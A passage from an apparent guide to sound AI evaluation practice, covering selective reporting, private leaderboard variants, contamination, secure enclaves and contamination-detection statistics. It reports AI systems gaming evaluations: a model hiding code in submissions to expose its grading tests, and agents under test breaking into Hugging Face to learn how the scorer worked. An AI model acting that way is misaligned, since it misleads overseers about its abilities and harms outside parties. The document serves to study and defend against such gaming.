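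1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If there are no real differences, an evaluator who makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level still has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive, and could report only that result. The plan can prevent this by naming one main comparison in advance. If all ten matter, the evaluator can test each at the 0.5% level, which lowers the chance of any false positive to about 5%.

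Real analyses usually share the same data, so they aren't independent, and the chance of at least one false positive in ten would be below 40%. But an evaluator can easily have more than ten to choose from. Vaccaro simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She varied the model, the system prompt, the content of the question, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices, which gave 2,430 combinations. Depending on the combination, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented this as evidence that it was robust. Each extra combination takes seconds to run and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist has to recruit and pay more people to run another experiment.

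Choosing among models inflates scores too. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model that would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. It tests each on 500 questions, with independent errors, so the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Some variants will be lucky. With errors that follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average land about two standard errors above the true value:

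expected best score ≈ 60 + 2.0 × 2.2 ≈ 64%

The developer gains about 4 points without improving anything. The gain is about 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 tries and about 2.25 for the best of 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few tries. The effect is stronger near a threshold. If 27 variants each have a 20% chance of passing the refusal test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%.

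The gain is smaller if every variant answers the same 500 questions, because an easy set lifts all the scores. If some variants really are better, part of the winner's lead is genuine. The developer can find out how much was luck by testing the winner again on fresh questions. In the example, its expected score would fall back to 60%.

### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large developers had been testing several private variants at once and publishing only the score of the one they preferred.

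Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images.

To test how much a second submission could raise a developer's best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gain was larger in simulations, but the paper is inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

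Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than rival models.

The site's operators disputed much of the paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gains depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere itself that year. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise.

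The last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Selection inflates scores because they are noisy, and a developer who can publish the higher of two scores tends to publish one that chance has raised. The margins on those scores were roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. By the arithmetic above, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. More votes would reduce the error, which may be why LMArena's estimate is lower.

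LMArena argues more convincingly that votes cast after the developer has chosen its variant gradually remove the inflation, because they work like a retest on new questions. But people pay most attention to a model's score when it first appears on the leaderboard, before those votes have come in. LMArena agreed to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

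Fresh votes also can't show readers how the rejected variants did. In an earlier reply, the Arena had stressed that it only published the score of the model that the developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the system and deprives the public of useful information about how well they are doing. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants a provider can test at once, perhaps at three. A simpler step would be to print the number of private variants next to each published score, so that readers could roughly allow for luck.

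### How much a disclosed choice can matter

Evaluators sometimes publish results under more than one rule so that readers can see how much the choice of rule mattered. METR (2026) did this in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks where the model is predicted to succeed half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score.

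METR's standing rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. All three figures came from the same runs, and METR said none was a robust measurement.

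Because METR already had the rule, readers know that it didn't pick 11.3 hours after comparing the three figures. That makes 11.3 hours the right figure to compare with METR's results for other models, though it may still be inaccurate, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

The statistical method can matter as well, even when nobody disputes the scores. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

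P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The software was supposed to find the h and β that best fitted the results, but until March 2026 it also mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

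The 3 March entry in METR's public list of updates reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." On its own, this would be a poor log entry, because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. About two weeks later, METR (2026) published a long explanation that gave both, along with tests of other choices METR could reasonably have made. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes with all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. In another check, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimate from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks and could be steeper. Most of the alternatives stayed within the published confidence intervals, which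 were very wide.

The harness can matter more than either of these. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for one model on one benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The lower score came from a standard harness, used for every developer, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

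OpenAI had argued for such features in July, after its previous model did badly on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) presents using them as a fairer test of what the model can do. A developer that proposes a new rule after a poor score may have a good case, but nobody can be sure it would have proposed the rule after a good score. ARC Prize kept its standard harness for comparisons between companies and promised to report both results with labels.

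It also published the scores at all six levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see that both headline scores are the best of six. Choosing the best score makes little difference with OpenAI's features, where scores ran from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it matters more on the standard harness, where they ran from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Press coverage soon dropped the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison. Evaluators who expect others to repeat a number would do well to state the condition it was measured under in the same sentence.

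Sometimes the test itself contains errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. Epoch released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts.

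Epoch already knew many models' scores when it made these corrections, which it couldn't have specified in advance because it didn't know which problems were wrong. But it warned readers before the new scores were ready, counted the changes and kept the first version available. Readers can therefore investigate whether the corrections favoured a particular model, and can state which version a score came from when they quote it.

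### Tests that have to change course

Some of the most useful testing can't follow a script. Suppose a red-teamer notices that the model becomes less careful when a request is written as a play. They should pursue this, and a plan that stopped them would make the evaluation worse. Developers also tend to give evaluators little time with an unreleased model. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration could add stress and lengthen projects, although they recommended it overall.

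The usual answer is to let people explore but to label planned and unplanned findings separately. In Vaccaro's template, researchers declare which analyses test an existing hypothesis and which are meant to generate new ones. In a safety evaluation, this distinction matters more for claims about how often an attack works than for claims that it works at all. One success proves that the model is vulnerable to the attack, however the tester found it. But if the red-teamer tried 40 disguises on 20 requests each, and the best got a useful answer to 12, then 60% is probably too high, because picking the best result favours lucky ones, as with the 27 variants. Here selective reporting would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The tester should write down the winning disguise, fix the scoring rule, and then try the disguise on a few hundred new requests. The report can then describe the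 discovery as unplanned and the success rate as planned.

A report that testers found nothing serious is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard they looked. The test plan can't list the attacks in advance, but it can fix the number of testers, their hours and tools, and what will count as a successful attack. It can also commit the evaluator to reporting every attack that meets that definition. Otherwise, a team that found three successful attacks could leave out the most embarrassing one by calling it out of scope.

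A developer might also misuse the label "exploratory" to dismiss an alarming result as unreliable. If a tester unexpectedly gets working instructions for a weapon from the model, the developer has reason enough to delay the launch while someone measures how often it happens.

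## Keeping test material away from the model and its developer

A test plan fixed in advance does little good if the model has already been exposed to the questions. Questions can leak at any time after they are written, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. Statistical checks can sometimes detect this exposure afterwards, but they are too uncertain to replace careful handling of the questions.

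### Questions on the public web

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. If an evaluator posts a benchmark on a public site, crawlers will probably collect it, along with papers that quote its questions and forum threads that discuss the answers.

Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can also use the string as a crude check, because a model that can complete it from the first half has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. However, the model may have learned the string from a page that discusses canaries, without seeing the test. Filtering is also up to the developer, and it misses copies without the string. Someone who pastes a single question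 into a blog post is unlikely to paste the canary too.

Evaluators can also post the questions in an encrypted file with the password beside it. Crawlers then store a file that is useless for training, while researchers can open it in seconds. This prevents accidental training on the questions until somebody posts an unencrypted copy.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Canadian institute mentions canary strings but concludes that public material is generally difficult to keep out of training data. The simplest alternative is not to publish. The Network's guidance on automated tests says that keeping the questions, the answers or both private reduces the risk. Hiding only the answers helps when they are hard to work out, as in advanced mathematics. It would not protect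 the invented refusal test, because a developer that has the 500 requests can train its model to refuse them without an answer key.

### Questions on the developer's servers

Private questions still have to reach the model. Most evaluators use an API, a connection that sends each prompt to the developer's computers and returns the reply. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, points out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this can reveal the test to the company being tested. The leak can be accidental, if the developer trains on its logs.

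The usual safeguard is a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the prompts and replies. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google has long used such arrangements, backed by contracts, to keep outside evaluators' prompts confidential. The evaluator can't inspect the developer's servers, so it has to trust the developer to keep the promise.

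A developer that promises not to train on the prompts can still keep and read them. A promise not to store them may have an exception for suspected misuse, and 500 requests for help with serious crimes are the kind of prompts a misuse filter should flag for staff to read. The evaluator should ask in writing which accounts the promise covers, whether it extends to flagged prompts, error logs and backups, and who can see them. If another company hosts the model, the evaluator needs the same promise from that company.

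A developer that broke such a promise would face risks. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 forum post, thought that bad publicity, uneasy employees and internal privacy rules made it unlikely that OpenAI would pull test questions out of its logs. He put the odds against it at two to one or better, which gives little assurance to someone who has spent months writing a test.

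Evaluators can also leak questions through the grader. When a language model grades the replies, the evaluator sends it the questions, the rubric and often the correct answers. If the grader runs on another company's servers, that company receives more than the developer of the tested model does. The evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own machines.

Another option is for a neutral host to run the tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets it keeps out of their training, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. Organisations can submit original datasets to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement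 requires organisations and developers to trust NIST instead of each other.

### Hiding the questions and the weights from each other

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. On an ordinary machine, the prompts, replies and weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. With the right hardware, they stay encrypted in memory and on the connections between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). An evaluation in an enclave generally goes like this:

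1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run in the enclave, including what it may send out.
2. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions. They release the keys only to an enclave that has passed the check.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the evaluator receives the replies.

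In August 2026, Google and four partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model of this class. "Double-blind" here means that neither the developer nor the evaluator can see the other's secrets, unlike in a medical trial, where it means that neither patients nor doctors know who got the treatment. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on NVIDIA's H100 hardware in Google's cloud, with OpenMined's PySyft software keeping each side's material private.

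AVERI, which researches AI auditing, tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. In an earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and the British institute tested the software without confidential material, using GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset.

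The 2026 pilot is good evidence that two organisations can do this with material they want to protect. It is weaker evidence for the most capable models, because Flash-Lite is small and larger models often run on many chips at once, so the data must stay encrypted as it moves between them. The Blackwell paper suggests that speed needn't be a serious obstacle, because changes to software and settings removed most of the slowdown it measured. The pilot's enclave was also in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the hardware to keep Google out.

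Commercial services are starting to offer similar protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Attestation can therefore also help show which model answered. But an enclave can't protect questions that leaked before the test, or questions the evaluator later reveals by sending the developer examples of bad replies to fix.

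### FrontierMath and its funder

Some leaks happen because the evaluator gives the questions to people who are entitled to them. An access list can record who has received which questions, when, why, and whether they also got the answers. It should include funders and contractors as well as the evaluator's staff. The list can't stop anyone from passing the questions on, but it lets the evaluator tell others who has them. Epoch AI failed to disclose this for its FrontierMath benchmark.

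Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had asked them not to email about the problems or work on them in the online tools Overleaf and Colab. The post's author believed that most of the mathematicians expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the benchmark.

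According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI commissioned and paid for the main set of 300 problems, after the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Under the terms, OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

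Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath with a lot of computing power, while every other model was below 2%. On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, but didn't yet explain that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

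It did so the next month, after the forum post appeared. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had specifically barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying and how much of the data OpenAI could see. But Epoch's statement says the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch had told some of them that an unnamed AI lab was providing funding, but hadn't told others. The contract therefore explains why contributors didn't know about OpenAI, but not why many of them didn't know that any AI company was involved.

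Press coverage was harsh, including Meyer's (2025) *Fortune* article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Much of the criticism concerned what OpenAI might have done with the problems. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them, but several commenters wanted it in writing. One contributor replied that even a written agreement might not be reassuring, since outsiders might be unable to check it and people often train on data without noticing.

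OpenAI could also have used the problems without training on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another forum post, includes the suggestion that the company could have used the problems to check a second model, which judges steps of reasoning and helps to train the main model. More simply, researchers could try many versions of a model and keep the changes that raised its FrontierMath score. No version would have trained on the problems, but the final score would be too high for the same reason that the best score among 27 private variants is too high.

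Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied this, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks were extremely valuable. This assurance is much broader than the verbal agreement because it covers choosing between versions as well as training. But it came from the company with the most to gain from the score, and it didn't cover later models.

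To settle such questions, Epoch planned to test o3 itself on a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions no developer would have. Epoch's Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed and OpenAI had never seen it, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Glazer as believing OpenAI's score but adding that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the independent test was done. Epoch's official statement then said that OpenAI would receive the held-out problems without the solutions. This protects the test less than withholding the problems too, because a developer with the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar ones for practice.

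Fifty problems is also a small number for the purpose. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems that its developer has seen and 15% of 50 others. The standard error of the gap is

√( 0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 50 ) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, so luck could plausibly explain the whole 10-point gap. A held-out set of this size could expose gross inflation, but it might easily miss a more modest advantage.

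When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found a score of around 10%. BusinessGhana reports that the higher December score probably came from a version that used more computing power than the public one, so the gap doesn't show that the December figure was dishonest. Because both the version and the computing power differed, comparing the two scores can't show whether access to the problems helped.

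Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly, unprompted. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. The FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI provided funding and still has exclusive access to a subset of the original problems, and it links to a conflict-of-interest statement. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions. On that collection's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively.

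Without the money, there might have been no benchmark. One commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the problems cost between $400,000 and $2 million. But a sponsor can pay for a test without receiving the questions. If it insists on having them, the evaluator can insist on the right to disclose that access from the first announcement, and can decline the funding if the sponsor refuses.

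### Copies, practice and new questions

A developer can train a model on a published test question without using its exact wording, by asking a language model to rewrite the question a thousand times with different names, numbers and phrasing. "How do I forge a prescription?" might become "How do I fake a doctor's signature to get pills?" A filter that looks for canary strings or exact matches would miss the rewritten versions. The developer may not know its training data contains them if it bought the data from a supplier that used the test as a template.

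The Canadian post warns about synthetic data of this kind. It recommends holding back part of every benchmark and using the model's score on that part as a control for its score on the rest. The evaluator should divide the questions at random, because otherwise one part may be harder than the other. The post says that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, but that only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce the risk. Doing so leaves other researchers with fewer questions to study and use.

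Holding questions back is less useful against a developer that trains on tasks of the same type, and even a few published examples are enough to show the format. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model then scored 75.7% on a different set that wasn't public, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to an announcement by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that Willison (2024) reposted. OpenAI broke no rule, because the set it used was published for training. But if the announcement hadn't disclosed this, readers could not have told that the model had been trained on this kind of puzzle.

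Practising for a test is hard to distinguish from learning the skill it measures. A model that has learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles should still do well when the format changes, but one that has learned only the format probably won't. The evaluator can therefore include some tasks that test the same skill in an unfamiliar format. If the score drops sharply on these, readers should be wary of applying the main score to anything beyond the test.

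Questions written after a model's training data ends are safer, as long as they aren't old questions in new words. Evaluators can also rule out leaked answers by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI does this with unsolved mathematical problems from a collection associated with Paul Erdős. Since Epoch set up the test, mathematicians or AI models have solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch lists each solution. On 29 October 2026 it reported that no model it had tested had training data from after June 2026, which was before the first of these solutions.

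This check depends on the cutoff dates that developers publish. It also can't rule out that a model had seen unpublished work or partial progress on a problem. As new models come out, their training data will include the published solutions, and the evaluator will have to retire those problems. Epoch says of its other collection of unsolved problems that each solution effectively removes a problem from the benchmark.

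Evaluators need to retire test questions, for example when someone posts them online or after a set number of tests over an API. The replacements may be easier or harder, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Evaluators can check for a change in difficulty by running a few older models on both sets. If all the models do worse on the new questions, the new set is probably harder. If only one model does worse, it may have seen the old set.

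### Answers found during the test

A model can also find the answers while taking the test, by searching the web or opening files it was not meant to see. On a coding task, for example, the project's version history may contain the fix the model is supposed to write.

The evaluator's first safeguard is to give the model only what the task requires. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives a model two tools, one for running Python code and one for submitting an answer. An evaluator who copies this design also has to block the Python code from reaching the internet, because code can go online without a search tool. The correct answers and the scoring code should be on a separate machine. If the task needs some internet access, the evaluator can allow a short list of addresses and block everything else, although an approved site may host more than the evaluator realises.

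Limits on web search can change what the test measures. If customers will use a model with search, they may learn little from its score without it. The evaluator could allow search but block known copies of the questions, though it won't find every copy, or it could write questions whose answers aren't online. It should record its choice in the test plan, along with how to score an answer that the model looked up.

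The second safeguard is to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote, ran and opened. Reviewers can look for mentions of the benchmark's name, files opened outside the working folder, or a correct answer with no steps leading to it. For its Erdős problems, Epoch publishes some transcripts of its own successful attempts, so outsiders can check them too. But each attempt can last up to 72 hours, and nobody can read many records of that length closely, so evaluators can use another language model to pick out suspicious passages for people to check. A model that has copied an answer may also write convincing steps for it, so a transcript with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the model solved the problem itself.

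Evaluators need to protect information about the scoring as well as the answers. OpenAI agents under test broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Epoch warned of fatal errors in FrontierMath about 18 months after announcing the benchmark. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch found them in a systematic, AI-assisted review. If the problems had been public, any mathematician who tried one could have reported an error. OpenAI was better placed than its rivals to spot errors because it could compare its model's answers with the official solutions. Exclusive access can therefore help a developer even if it never trains on the questions.

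Epoch has made 12 of the 338 current problems public. A sample of this size can tell outsiders more than one might expect, if someone independent draws it at random. If a third of the problems were faulty, the chance of drawing 12 sound ones would be

(2/3)¹² ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. An evaluator could release such a sample with every new version and lose only a few questions. But readers need the expertise to recognise a faulty problem, and in research mathematics few people have it. The sample also tells them much less if the evaluator picks the problems, since it will naturally pick ones it is proud of.

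The Canadian post argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, so that readers can interpret the results, judge their quality and, where feasible, repeat the work. It accepts three reasons for withholding material: some datasets contain dangerous information, for example about weapons; some findings would show people how to attack a model; and some questions would become useless if developers trained on them. For dangerous datasets, the post asks evaluators to explain how they created and checked the data, and perhaps to publish invented examples in place of the real ones.

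It also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it. For the refusal test, the public report could describe the types of crime covered and the scoring rule, while a government institute examined the requests themselves. The developer could receive the requests its model had answered, and the evaluator would then retire them.

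This division is sensible, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what is too sensitive to publish. An evaluator could hide badly written questions by calling them a contamination risk. To prevent this, the evaluator could let an independent reviewer examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the number of faulty questions the reviewer found. The reviewer would go on the access list, and shouldn't work for a developer or hope to sell the questions to one. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the prompts or replies, so the reviewer may also be the only person who can investigate a developer's complaint that the evaluator scored a reply wrongly.

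Evaluators can publish the rest of the questions when they retire them, except any that are dangerous. Readers can then look for errors and work out how much the errors affected the old scores. By then, though, the developer may have been selling the model for a year.

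## Checking whether a model has already seen the test

An evaluator who can't rule out that a model has seen the test can look for signs that it has. The methods depend on whether the evaluator can search the training data, read the probabilities the model gives to each word, or see only the model's answers. Outsiders testing a commercial model can usually see only its answers.

A model can have seen test questions in training without its score being much inflated. The developers of the Llemma mathematics models published their training data and found a few questions in it from GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. But *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models did about as well on new questions of the same kind as on the old ones. An evaluator therefore has to know whether a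 method checks for the test in the training data or for its effect on the score.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually do this with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. They take every run of, say, 13 words in each question and look for training documents that contain any of them. Shorter runs produce many coincidental matches, because unrelated documents often share short phrases.

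Longer runs are easy to break. Take this invented question:

> A baker sells 12 loaves an hour and opens for 7 hours. How many loaves does she sell in 5 days?

It has 21 words, and so nine runs of 13. All nine contain the word "opens", so replacing it with "trades" leaves nothing for the search to find. A fuller rewrite might be:

> In every hour of its seven-hour day a bakery gets through a dozen loaves. What is the total over five days?

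A reworded test question can have the same answer and solution steps as the original without sharing any two consecutive words with it. A model trained on the reworded question would have a clear advantage on the original, and even a search for matching two-word sequences would miss it.

Besides deliberate rewording and synthetic data, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) lists online discussions as a source of rephrased benchmark questions. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that matching surface wording doesn't easily catch translated copies either. Developers can instead compare texts by meaning, using numerical summaries called embeddings. This catches more rewrites, but someone has to set a similarity threshold, and a strict one will throw out ordinary arithmetic exercises.

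A match can also be misleading. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in almost any training set, even one that contains none of the questions.

Normally, only the developer can search the training data for test questions. An evaluator who has to rely on the developer's report should ask how long the compared runs of text were, what counted as a match, and which data the search covered. A search of only the web pages used early in training would miss benchmark questions copied into the smaller, hand-picked datasets that developers use later, where they may raise the score more.

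### Reading the probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can feed the model a test question and see how likely it rated each token in the question. Membership tests use these probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in the training data.

The simplest one averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Min-K% looks only at the most surprising ones:

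Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the K% of tokens in x with the lowest p

For a question of 20 tokens with K set to 20%, the evaluator would average the four least likely tokens. Most texts contain a few odd words or numbers to which a model would assign a low probability. If the model assigns even those a fairly high probability, it may have seen the text before. The text may also just be predictable, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off using texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data.

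Researchers grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.60 for Min-K% and 0.59 for the simple average on 11 open models whose training data are public, even after pooling the scores over whole datasets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two likely reasons for such poor results. Developers train on enormous amounts of text and often pass over each document only once, which may leave little trace of it in the model. Unseen texts also usually share so many phrases with seen ones that the two are hard to tell apart.

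Some earlier results looked much better, but many of them came from comparing texts of different ages. Researchers took Wikipedia articles written after a model's training data ended, which the model could not have seen, and compared them with older articles from its training data. The two groups differed in subject matter as well as in whether the model had seen them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) replaced the older group with equally old articles held out of the training data. Min-K% and similar tests still separated the groups, although the model had trained on neither.

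A test that never consults the model can also separate seen texts from unseen ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes several such tests, including ones that judge whether a text comes from before or after 2023. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) used only word counts to classify texts in six datasets that researchers had used to validate membership tests, and found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all six. An evaluator who compares a 2021 benchmark with questions written in 2026 should run such a blind test first. If word counts can separate the two sets, a difference in the model's probabilities is weak evidence that the model has seen the benchmark.

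### The order test

Oren and colleagues found a better comparison, based on the order of the questions. A benchmark is usually a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect a model that never saw the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned the order along with the questions.

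The evaluator joins the questions into one long text and calculates how likely the model finds it. They then shuffle the questions many times and repeat the calculation for each shuffle. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose 2 of 99 shuffles are at least as likely as the published order. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 orders, so it would be in the top three only 3% of the time. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the published order as one of the possible orders. Without it, an evaluator who tried 99 shuffles and found none as likely would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

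With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million shuffles of the whole file. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a version that needs less computation. It splits the file into blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and compares the log-probability of the published order with the average for the shuffled orders. A standard t-test then checks whether the published order tends to have the higher log-probability.

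To see how sensitive this is, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, detection began to work at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues also tried their method on public models and eight real benchmarks. Only one result stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC, a science test. They reported 38 p-values in all, and 38 independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 4% of the time. They reasonably treated the result as borderline.

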